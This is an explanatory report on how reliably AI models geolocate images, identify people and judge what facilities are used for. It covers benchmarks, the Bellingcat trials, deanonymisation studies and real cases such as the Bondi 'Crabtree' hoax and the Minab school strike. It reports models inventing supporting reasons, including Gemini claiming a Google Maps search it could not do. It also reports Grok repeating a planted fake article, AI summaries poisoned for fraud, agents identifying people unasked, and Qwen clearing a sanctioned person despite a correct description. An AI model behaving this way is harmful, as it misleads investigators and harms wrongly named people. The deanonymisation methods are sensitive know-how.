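Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer only twice. It gave few answers mainly because it ran out of steps, which happened 97 times, so the answers it did give probably came from places where a clear clue turned up early. An analyst who allowed it more steps might get more answers, but not necessarily of the same quality. With a limit of 80 steps, its average score in the championship rounds rose from 594 to 1,729, still far below the best agents.

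Mao and colleagues also examined why four models failed on GeoGuesser Bench. For the coordinate tasks, they counted an error of more than 333 km or a missing answer as a failure. They found mistakes in reading the scene in only about 15% of these failures, and poor planning or exploration in nearly 80%. A model that gets a single photo and no chance to look around can't fail by searching badly, so its errors will have a different mix of causes.

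### Which places models get wrong

The second half of EarthWhere has 310 frames from online videos in which people solve location puzzles. The 122 frames from YouTube mostly show Europe and America, and the 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili mostly show China. When the answer was an address, Qian and colleagues gave credit for each correct level, from the country down to the street, until the first error. Without web search, the models averaged 61.2% on the YouTube frames and 18.5% on the Bilibili frames.

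Where the answer was a pair of coordinates, they counted the share of guesses within a set distance. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search:

| Distance from the true location | YouTube frames | Bilibili frames |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 66% | 6% |
| Within 5 km | 74% | 17% |
| Within 20 km | 80% | 34% |
| Within 200 km | 85% | 55% |

Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. That is plausible, but the people who made the videos chose the pictures, so the Chinese puzzles may have been harder.

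Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing random points near the centre of each city. Accuracy was only about 2 points higher in developed regions on average, but mean errors differed by 50% or more for most models. The earlier *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (2025) found a similar pattern with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which missed by an average of 399 km for cities in developed countries and 806 km for those in developing ones. A model may therefore be right about equally often in both but miss by much more in developing regions when it is wrong.

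Many errors are mix-ups between places that look alike. The models in the *GeoAgent* study put Thai locations in Vietnam 23% of the time and Vietnamese locations in Thailand 18% of the time. They often described the tropical plants and motorcycle traffic correctly but still chose the wrong country. They did worst on Mozambique, placing 67% of its locations in another country.

A model can also confuse similar-looking places that are far apart. Di Gisi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a photo of the harbour at Marzamemi in Sicily. With one prompt, it took the palm trees, the arched building and the warm light as signs of Tyre in Lebanon. With a different prompt, it mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and chose Crete. An investigator who ran only the first prompt could have wrongly reported that the photo showed Lebanon, whereas running both would at least have revealed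 the disagreement.

The *GeoAgent* models were good at refining a first guess that was roughly right, but they rarely recovered from a bad one by exploring more views. In the rounds where they finally named the right city, their first guess was typically 847 km off, compared with 2,341 km in the rounds where they failed. Removing the limit on the number of steps didn't help.

### When the web helps

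Web search has mixed effects on how accurately models place photos. On EarthWhere's country task, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points, and by 13.2 points for GPT-4o. The pictures contained little that anyone could type into a search engine. In one case, GPT-4o identified the country from the trees and fencing style without search, but overlooked both when search was available.

On the street-level frames, which contain more signs and other details, search raised the average score slightly, from 72% to 77% for YouTube and from 21% to 23% for Bilibili. Search helped Jia and colleagues' model more. On street photos with readable shop signs, tools raised the share of guesses within 1 km of the correct location from 9% to 20%.

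GeoGuesser Bench had similarly uneven results. Search raised the scores of 7 of 13 models in the championship rounds but only 4 of 13 on the other coordinate tasks. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mostly because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used so many steps searching that it scored zero in all 42 rounds.

Web access doesn't necessarily make an agent better at locating photos. Search is most likely to help when the photo contains a name, and least likely to help when it shows an empty road, where an analyst may need the most assistance.

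### Right place, invented reasons

Investigators have to show how they located a photo, so the model's explanation matters as well as its answer. Talreja and colleagues asked Casapu and two other top players to write down the clues they used, and collected 800 explanations for the 500 scenes. The researchers then had a language model score, from 0 to 100, how much each explanation from a vision-language model overlapped with a player's.

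The experts didn't always cite the same clues, and their explanations scored 57 when compared with one another. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. To set a lower bound, the researchers had a text model write an explanation from the name of the city and country, without the photo, and it scored 18. Two small open models that did see the photos, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, scored only 22 and 24.

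In their explanations, models sometimes cited clues that weren't in the picture or treated a common feature as unique to one country. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because of a roadside post it called specifically German. The same model correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but said it had confirmed the exact village with a Google Maps search when it had no access to Google Maps.

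James Hays, who worked on the study, thinks the models recognise a place first and generate reasons afterwards. He told Georgia Tech that this would explain why their invented details so often fit the correct answer. If he is right, a convincing list of clues is weak evidence that the location is correct. Casapu worked in the opposite order, using each clue to narrow the options.

The models also overlooked small details that the experts relied on, such as distant signs, snow poles beside a road and the stripes at the end of a bridge. This may be because the software shrinks a photo before the model processes it, which would blur such details. An analyst can sometimes get around this by cropping the photo to the important part and submitting that separately.

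An analyst should check the photo for each clue in a model's explanation. Someone who copies the explanation into a report unchecked could give a court false evidence, even if the location is correct.

### Bellingcat's two trials

Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, has tested chatbots on locating photos since 2023. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, wrote in April 2025 that the chatbots had improved dramatically. He compared them to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster, but the result still needs checking (quoted in Willison, 2025).

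Bellingcat published a larger trial in June 2025. It tested 20 models on 25 holiday photos that its staff had taken, with at least one from every continent. The photos ranged from cities to remote countryside, and some had no obvious clues such as signs or buildings. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood or a trail. It compared the models with Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool.

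According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best at locating photos. A few ChatGPT models slightly outperformed Google Lens, a free tool that already existed, but most of the chatbots did worse than Lens.

Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with 24 models. It used only 20 of the photos because it had published the other five. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article, reports that Google's AI Mode came first, ahead of the previous winner. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 but below older versions of Gemini and GPT.

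Surprisingly, GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high. Given a photo of a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high had named the correct street, while GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. Bellingcat also tested GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, on five of the hardest photos, and it did no better than o4-mini-high.

One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In the June trial, most models recognised the Netherlands, but many picked Scheveningen, a nearby resort that also has a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so a closer look at the dunes would have ruled it out. In August, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro both chose a beach in France. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

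OpenAI stopped offering o4-mini-high, the June winner, when it released GPT-5. Twenty photos are too few to rank models that performed similarly, and all of these models are now old. It is unclear whether Bellingcat has repeated the trial in 2026.

The newer release also scored lower on the 80 coordinate tasks that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, where GPT-5.5 averaged 3,468 points and GPT-5.4 averaged 4,221. GPT-5.5 was more accurate when it answered, but it left 18 tasks unfinished. Anyone who depends on a model for this work would benefit from testing each new version on the same set of unpublished photos with known locations.

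### What the tests leave out

None of these tests uses footage from a war. Such footage is often dark, shaky or heavily compressed, and the person who posted it may have cropped it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues accepted only images with at least a million pixels. Mao and colleagues came closest to testing cropping when they hid the top or bottom half of every view. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, GPT-5.5 kept 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. This was still easier than working from a cropped video, because the agents could tilt the camera to see part of what was missing.

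Street View pictures also contain clues that a phone video lacks. Expert players often recognise the camera car or the camera's quality, and a model might learn to do the same. But social media photos may be easier in some respects. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images that resemble social media posts.

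Most of the tests provide little evidence about places without Street View, which include mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. The low scores on the Bilibili frames suggest that models may do badly in such places, but this evidence covers only one country. A wrong guess is also harder to catch there, because the analyst has no street-level pictures to compare with the video.

The tests also leave out deliberate lies. Their pictures come without captions or with true hints, while videos from conflicts often come with false captions. When Qian and colleagues gave models one to three correct clues along with a photo, scores generally rose, so the models do use the accompanying text. A false caption might mislead them just as effectively, but the experiment didn't test one. A later section covers misplaced war images, a test of chatbots on news photos by Columbia University's Tow Center,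 and whether a model's stated confidence can help identify bad guesses.

The largest gap is precision. The strictest distance in any of these tests is 1 km, and a circle of that radius covers about 3.1 square kilometres. In a town with 1,000 buildings per square kilometre, the circle would contain about 3,100 buildings. A model could therefore get full credit for the Dorvik video and still point to the wrong building. With a guess that close, the analyst would not have had to search four towns with tram tracks, but would still have had to find the right bend and line up the water tower with the church.

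## How often do models name the wrong person?

When researchers had an agent search the web for the people behind 338 anonymised forum profiles, one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. In other experiments from 2026, the share of wrong names ranged from about 1%, for a system that answered only when it was very confident, to more than half, for agents that listed every candidate they considered. Nearly all of these tests used people whom the system could in principle find. In a real case the right person may not be in the data, and a system with a 1% error rate in a test can then be wrong most of the time.

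Models name the wrong person in four main ways. They merge two people who share a name, link an account to someone who only resembles its owner, invent a face or name that isn't in the evidence, or repeat a false name that someone planted in a source. Researchers have measured the merging and linking errors in some detail, but the evidence on invented faces comes mostly from news reports.

### Linking an account to a person

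In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles, but kept broader details such as employers and hobbies. An agent then searched the web for the person, which cost $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers ran similar tests on two small groups of Reddit users and on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names.

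| People to identify | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Wrong per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 10% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 7 | 28% |
| 36 Reddit users seeking career advice | 9 | 1 | 26 | 10% |
| 33 interviewed scientists | 9 | 2 | 22 | 18% |

The three small groups can't support firm error rates. There was also no answer key for the scientists, so the researchers judged those matches by hand. They counted two as wrong because the interviews contradicted the proposed person's career.

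They also built a larger test in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system turned every profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles had similar numbers, and kept the 100 Hacker News accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model picked the best of these or none, and a stronger model checked the match and gave it a confidence rating. By accepting only matches above a certain rating, the researchers could choose how many errors to tolerate and measure how many people the system still found.

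At 90% precision the system found 54% of the people, and at 99% precision it found 45%. An older statistical method found 0.1% at either level. The 99% result is not very stable. At that level the system makes about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so a few errors determine where the cut-off falls. In a separate run with the same pool, the system found 33% of the people at 99% precision.

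Recall also falls as the pool of candidate accounts grows. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 accounts and 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million, which is probably a reasonable guess.

People who reveal little are much harder to find. In another test, the system had to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in a large film forum with the same users' posts in smaller ones, using only their comments on films. It found 2.8% of them at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. Among users who had discussed just one film in both places, it found 3% at 90% precision, compared with 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. The Hacker News users had published their own names, so they were probably less careful about personal details than someone trying to stay anonymous.

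### What agents do with a wrong candidate

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews about using AI at work. Each interview drew on public facts about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the researchers removed the names. The five best of 15 model set-ups included the right name among their answers for 47% to 48% of the interviews.

An agent could name several people for one interview, and most of the names were wrong. For the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of the names were right. Of the names that the models marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. But the labels don't mean the same thing in every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44% of the names marked "high" were right, compared with 97% of those marked "very high".

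Finding the right person's name was usually the difficult step. Once it appeared in the search results, the agents chose it 91% of the time. When they didn't choose it, they named the wrong person 82% of the time.

Models also seem too willing to explain away evidence against a candidate. Wen and Li replaced true details in 143 interviews with plausible false ones, which cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%. Several models noticed that the details contradicted their candidate, but attributed the contradictions to transcript errors and kept the name. They happened to be right, because the researchers had planted the contradictions. In a real investigation, though, a contradiction such as the wrong employer or decade is often the only sign that the model has named the wrong person.

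*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals during ordinary analysis tasks, without being asked to identify anyone. An analyst who asks only for a summary of a channel's posts might therefore also get a name that nobody had planned to check.

### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose the police want to know who posted the Dorvik video. They have 10,000 local residents' accounts, and exactly one belongs to the poster. A model compares each account with the channel that posted the video. It matches the right account 90% of the time, and it wrongly reports a match for one in every 1,000 of the others (a false match rate of 0.1%).

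That sounds very accurate, but there are 9,999 wrong accounts, and 0.1% of them is about ten. The model can be expected to report ten false matches and 0.9 true ones. The chance that any given match is right is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

More evidence can raise this figure a lot if it fits few of the wrong people. Suppose the police know that the person lives in northern Dorvik, as does one in 20 of the other residents. On average, only about half of one false match would remain out of the ten. Then they learn that the person regularly posts photos from one street, which is true of one in 50 of the others.

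| Evidence | False matches left | True matches left | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's match alone | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Also lives in the northern Dorvik | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% |
| Also posts photos from the same street | 0.01 | 0.9 | 99% |

As with matching features in a photo, these figures hold only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the model already relied on mentions of the northern Dorvik, checking the town again will rule out hardly any false matches. Matching street photos also rule out fewer people once the town is known, because people who live in one town photograph the same streets.

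A smaller pool also helps. If phone records show that only 200 of the residents were near the building that morning, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.2, and a match is right about 82% of the time. This works only if the person who posted the video is among the 200. If someone reposted it from another country, they wouldn't be in the pool, and every match would be wrong.

Many systems return only the best candidate, so an analyst may never see that other people match about as well. One name with a list of matching details looks convincing, but it would not if the system also showed ten others with similar lists, so it is worth asking for the runners-up.

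Lermen and colleagues give a formula for cases in which some people have no match in the data:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches for which the right person is in the pool. R is the share of those searches that end in the right name, and M is the share that end in a wrong one. F is the share of the other searches in which the system names somebody anyway. Suppose R is 45%, M is 0.4% and F is 1%. Then 99% of the names the system gives are right if the right person is in the pool for every search, but 31% are right if that is true for only one search in 100.

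Lermen and colleagues also report that their method, with a strict enough threshold, could find at least 9% of users at 90% precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is thin. By the formula, 90% precision would require the system to wrongly name at most about one in a million of the people who have no match, and the researchers tested roughly 5,000 such people. Even if the system named none of them, the true rate of wrong names could still be as high as 0.06%, and then only about 1.5% of the names it gave would be right. They acknowledge that the estimate varies a lot when matches are so rare.

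### Two people with the same name

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI summary above the search results described him as a convicted sex offender. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that the summary also listed several offences and said he was on the national sex offender registry. All of this was false. According to MacIsaac, the details came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* adds that the other man was from Newfoundland.

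The articles may have been accurate about the man they described, but the summary made an entity resolution error. It attached his record to a well-known musician, apparently because the two shared a surname and a region. People then acted on the summary without opening the articles, and the First Nation later apologised publicly.

MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. He had said in December that Google had apologised, but he alleged in his statement of claim that it hadn't, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. No court tested the claims. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that he ended the lawsuit on July 29 and that neither side immediately commented.

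Profiles of less famous people have similar problems. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues gave an agent only the names of ten consenting people and had it compile a profile of each from public pages. They ran the test in February 2026 with two open Qwen models. The full version of their system added a stage that merged duplicate entries and settled conflicts between sources.

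| Method | Claims that were right | Known facts found | Fields with contradictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the merging stage | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 hours |
| Agent without it | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 hours |

About one claim in five was wrong even in the better version. Not all of these errors were cases of mistaken identity, because an outdated job title also counts as wrong, and the study doesn't separate the two. One profile still contained references to several American and European universities that the system couldn't reconcile. The comparison probably favours the human analyst somewhat, since the answer key began with a manual search that the ten people then corrected. The ten were also members of the research team with pages about their work, which makes them easier to profile than most people.

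One simple precaution is to check for namesakes before collecting anything. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that gathers public material by well-known experts. The tool first runs a web search and asks a model whether the name could refer to several people. If so, the user has to choose one, and if no user is present, the tool stops.

### Checking customers against a sanctions list

Banks check their customers against lists of people under sanctions, and most of the resulting alerts concern someone who merely has a similar name. Some banks also search the news for reports of crime involving a customer, a practice known as adverse-media screening. Public error rates for this screening are hard to find. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) only warns that its system may merge people who share a name or miss reports that spell a name differently.

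*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) provides a good test for sanctions lists, using 12,200 invented customers of a Turkish bank. Some represented people on the British and EU lists, with their names misspelled or transliterated differently. Others were innocent people who shared a listed person's name but had a clearly different date of birth, or who shared the date of birth but had a different, similar-looking surname.

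An ordinary name-matching program raised the alerts. Three open models decided whether to clear each one or escalate it to an investigator. They followed a written policy that didn't count small date differences, such as a swapped day and month, as conflicts. Huyut compared the models with a rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | Innocent customers with an alert wrongly escalated |
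|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 5.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17 | 0.4% |

The models were much better than the rule at telling similar surnames apart, but each let through about 2% of the people on the lists. Nearly all the misses by DeepSeek's model involved slightly different dates, which it treated as a conflict, contrary to the policy. Gemma treated reordered or mistyped names as different names. Qwen's model usually described the match correctly but cleared the person anyway, so a supervisor who read only its reasons would not have noticed the error.

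The first analysis suggested that the models were about as safe as the rule. Huyut then found that a programming error had given 21 listed customers dates of birth that conflicted with the lists. The rule had correctly cleared them, but the test counted this as a failure. The table leaves these customers out of the first column of results.

The step that missed the most people came before any language model was involved. The name-matching program found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names were spelled the Turkish way, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". A second search method, which compared names by meaning and by sound-alike patterns learned from many languages, raised this to 74%, but the other 26% never reached a model or an analyst.

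Huyut suggests having a program compare the dates of birth and the model compare only the names, though nobody has tested this combination. It would also need dates of birth, which were recorded for every listed person in the test. The innocent namesakes in the test were at least five years older or younger than the listed people. A news article often gives only a name, an age and a town, so an agent that works from news has less information than these models had.

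Relying on a second model's agreement isn't safe either. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, asked two of Anthropic's Claude models whether pairs of similar author names belonged to one person. The models agreed with high confidence on seven pairs, and a manual check found that they were right about six. The seventh pair was two researchers with the surname Kim who had different given names but many of the same co-authors. Both models relied on the co-authors and overlooked the given names.

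### The "unmasked" agent in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users uploaded stills from a witness's video and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask. Grok generated images of an unmasked man, which spread as if they were real photos of the agent. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) found several versions, including one in which the man was smiling.

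A model can't recover the part of a face that a mask covers, because no frame shows it. Instead, it fills the gap with a plausible mouth and jaw. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, said in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that such a picture can be clear and still be useless for identifying anyone.

By the same evening, the picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. It is unclear where the name came from. People may have searched for a face like the invented one, or someone may have made the name up. Neither Tuquero nor NPR reports that Grok supplied it. Grok did draw the face, but people asked for the picture, presented it as real and spread it with a name.

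The misidentification harmed at least two men. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, looks like the man in the pictures, but told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. Angry strangers filled his Facebook page with comments, and Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. The other man, Steve Grove, is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. News organisations, including his own paper, identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, partly from court records about an earlier incident in which a car dragged him.

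The accusation against Sunil Tripathi after the Boston bombing also began with a resemblance, but the grainy picture in that case showed the actual suspect. People compared Grove with an invented face. A search based on such a face can identify the right person only by luck, and anyone else it identifies is innocent.

### "Edward Crabtree" and the Bondi Beach attack

Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025. A video showed a bystander wrestling a gun from one of them. The bystander was Ahmed Al Ahmed, a shop owner who had come to Australia from Syria. Within hours, social media users were insisting that he was really Edward Crabtree.

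Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the name to a purported hospital interview with Crabtree on The Daily, a site registered on the day of the attack. The article put the attack on Saturday at 2:47 p.m. instead of Sunday at 6:40 p.m., and most of the site's other links did not work. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* adds that a Belgian journalist noticed the reporter's portrait changed whenever the page reloaded.

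According to the Australian technology news site Information Age, Grok got the name right at first, answering "Ahmed" when an X user asked for the hero's real name. A second user then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok repeated the story, including an invented visit by the prime minister. After other users objected, its answers mostly improved, but it still occasionally mentioned Crabtree, once to someone who had asked about writing a children's book.

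People invented Crabtree, showed Grok the article and passed its answer on as confirmation. Grok replaced a correct answer, which established news outlets supported, with one from a page that was at most a day old. In a later reply to Information Age, it identified the source of the name as a newly registered and apparently AI-generated site, so it could have found these signs of a fake if it had checked before answering.

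Grok also made errors about the attack that can be explained without a planted source. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok called the video of the struggle an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It misidentified Ahmed in a picture as an Israeli hostage of Hamas, citing CNN and other news media. It also attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone and labelled a genuine photo of a bleeding survivor as staged, which conspiracy theorists then shared.

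At least one misidentification that week came from people rather than a model. Another man in Sydney had the same first and last name as one of the suspects, and people who searched for the suspect on Facebook found his page and spread his photo. EBU Spotlight notes that he posted a video defending himself while the surviving suspect was in hospital in critical condition, so he couldn't have been the gunman.

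A planted identity can also be used for fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI alleges an Oregon man manipulated Google's AI summaries to present him as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. A victim who looked him up would have found seemingly independent confirmation that he had supplied himself. A later section describes experiments that use planted web pages to measure how often such manipulation works.

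## How often do models mistake what a facility is used for?

No one seems to have published how often language models mistake a civilian building for a military one, or the reverse. In the closest public test, an ordinary image classifier correctly identified a facility's use in about half of the newer satellite images. The best-documented real case is the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed more than 150 people. Most accounts blame an outdated database entry, and officials and reporters disagree about how much AI contributed.

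### Why use is harder to establish than location

An analyst can establish a building's location by matching a skyline, and that location won't change. The building's use has to be inferred from signs such as fences, vehicles, entrances and playgrounds, most of which have more than one explanation. Suppose a satellite image of a clinic shows a flat-roofed building in a walled yard with three trucks at the gate. The trucks could be making deliveries to a clinic or to a weapons store. A playground would be better evidence of civilian use, though some military bases house families and may have playgrounds too.

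Buildings with different uses can also have the same layout. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that UN investigators had found a complex at Al-Hasakah in Syria that resembled plans for a uranium enrichment plant in Libya. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, and his colleagues soon identified it as a cotton-spinning factory. The resemblance was weak evidence of enrichment because a large industrial hall can hold spinning machines as easily as centrifuges.

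Use also changes over time, so a correct record can become wrong without anyone touching it. If a share c of the military sites on a list becomes civilian each year, the share that is no longer military after t years is

1 − (1 − c)^t

Suppose one site in 500 changes in this way each year, so c is 0.2%. A list of 1,000 sites would then contain about 14 that are no longer military if the records were seven years old, and about 39 if they were 20 years old. Nobody has published the real rate of change, but even a very low rate matters when a military strikes 1,000 targets in a day.

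A model can get a facility's use wrong even if it reads its material perfectly. The picture may be old, or the model may have no picture and repeat a wrong label from a record. If an analyst asks for a summary of a database entry that describes a school as a naval facility, a model that repeats the description would get full marks on a test of whether summaries match their sources.

### What the satellite tests measure

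*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used collection of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries, sorted into 62 uses of buildings and land, including military facilities, educational institutions, hospitals and prisons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) used part of the collection to test whether a classifier trained on older images still works on newer ones. The classifier, trained on images from before 2013, correctly classified about 60% of other images from those years but only 53% of images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy on the newer images was lowest in Africa, at 32%.

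These figures don't apply directly to a language model of 2026. The classifier was small and judged each image without any text, whereas an agent could look up the address. Choosing among 62 categories is also harder than choosing between military and civilian, and many of the classifier's errors probably came from confusing two civilian uses. But a real site may be harder to classify if its use has changed, because a school on the former grounds of a naval base doesn't look like a typical school or a typical base.

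In *Good at captioning, bad at counting*, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that GPT-4V, a vision-language model, described satellite images well but was poor at counting and locating the objects in them. This makes it harder for the model to judge what a facility is used for, since an analyst may need to count the vehicles in a yard or notice that a wall has a second gate. Newer models are probably better at counting and locating objects.

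Investigators need to know how often a model confuses military and civilian sites and whether it can identify what a building was used for on a particular date, but none of these three studies reports the first or tests the second.

The best-known accuracy figures for military AI measure how well software identifies objects, which is a different task from determining what a facility is used for. Software could correctly label every truck outside the Dorvik clinic without determining whether the building is a clinic. Air Force Times reports that the image-recognition software in Maven, the US targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

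An experimental US Air Force system did even worse. In 2021 a general told Defense One that its accuracy was roughly 25% in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data.

### How people have misread sites

People made serious errors of this kind long before they used AI. On August 20, 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials said that the plant had links to Osama bin Laden and that a soil sample from nearby contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They said at first that they knew of no medicines made there, although the plant was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine. They also hadn't known that a new owner had bought it a few months earlier. The 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

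The US officials relied heavily on one secret sample and missed ordinary facts about the plant's products and owner that would have been much easier to check. Senior members of the Clinton administration continued to defend the decision, so the case remains disputed.

In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. The embassy had moved to its new site in 1996, but CIA director George Tenet told Congress that several US databases still listed its old address. Planners checked for protected buildings nearby but found none because the records were wrong.

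*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. That figure covers misidentified people as well as buildings. It is also a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, so it doesn't measure how often US forces identified a target correctly. Crootof's examples include the 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. She thinks the operators took ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was legitimate.

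### A school on former military land

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in the same compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), summarising CNN's reporting. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) adds that a playground and sports markings had been visible for years.

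More evidence was publicly available online. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. In *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, Ali and Stewart (2026) used archived copies of that website to confirm that the school was next to the IRGC compound. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

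At least one US analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry, which still described an Iranian naval facility.

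The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Outdated data was a problem before Minab, and some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old.

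The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up, and a careful viewer could have seen the fence in it. The label was probably a bigger problem than the imagery. Albergotti explains that someone who believes a compound is military has little reason to doubt it after seeing one recent image, but may notice the new wall when comparing that image with an older one.

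Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained general alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". One source said the officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

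### The strike and the inquiries

February 28 was a school day. When the war began that morning, the school announced that it was closing and called parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had 30 minutes or less. The first missile struck between about 11:15 and 11:30. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff then moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, which the second missile hit. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, collected these accounts. Most describe two missiles, but some describe three. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number as unknown in July.

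Open-source investigators soon worked out who was probably responsible. Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door on the day of the attack. According to Just Security, munitions experts also matched photos of fragments to Tomahawk parts, and only the United States is known to use Tomahawks in this war. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. By March 11, a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, later said only that the attack "correlated" with a US strike.

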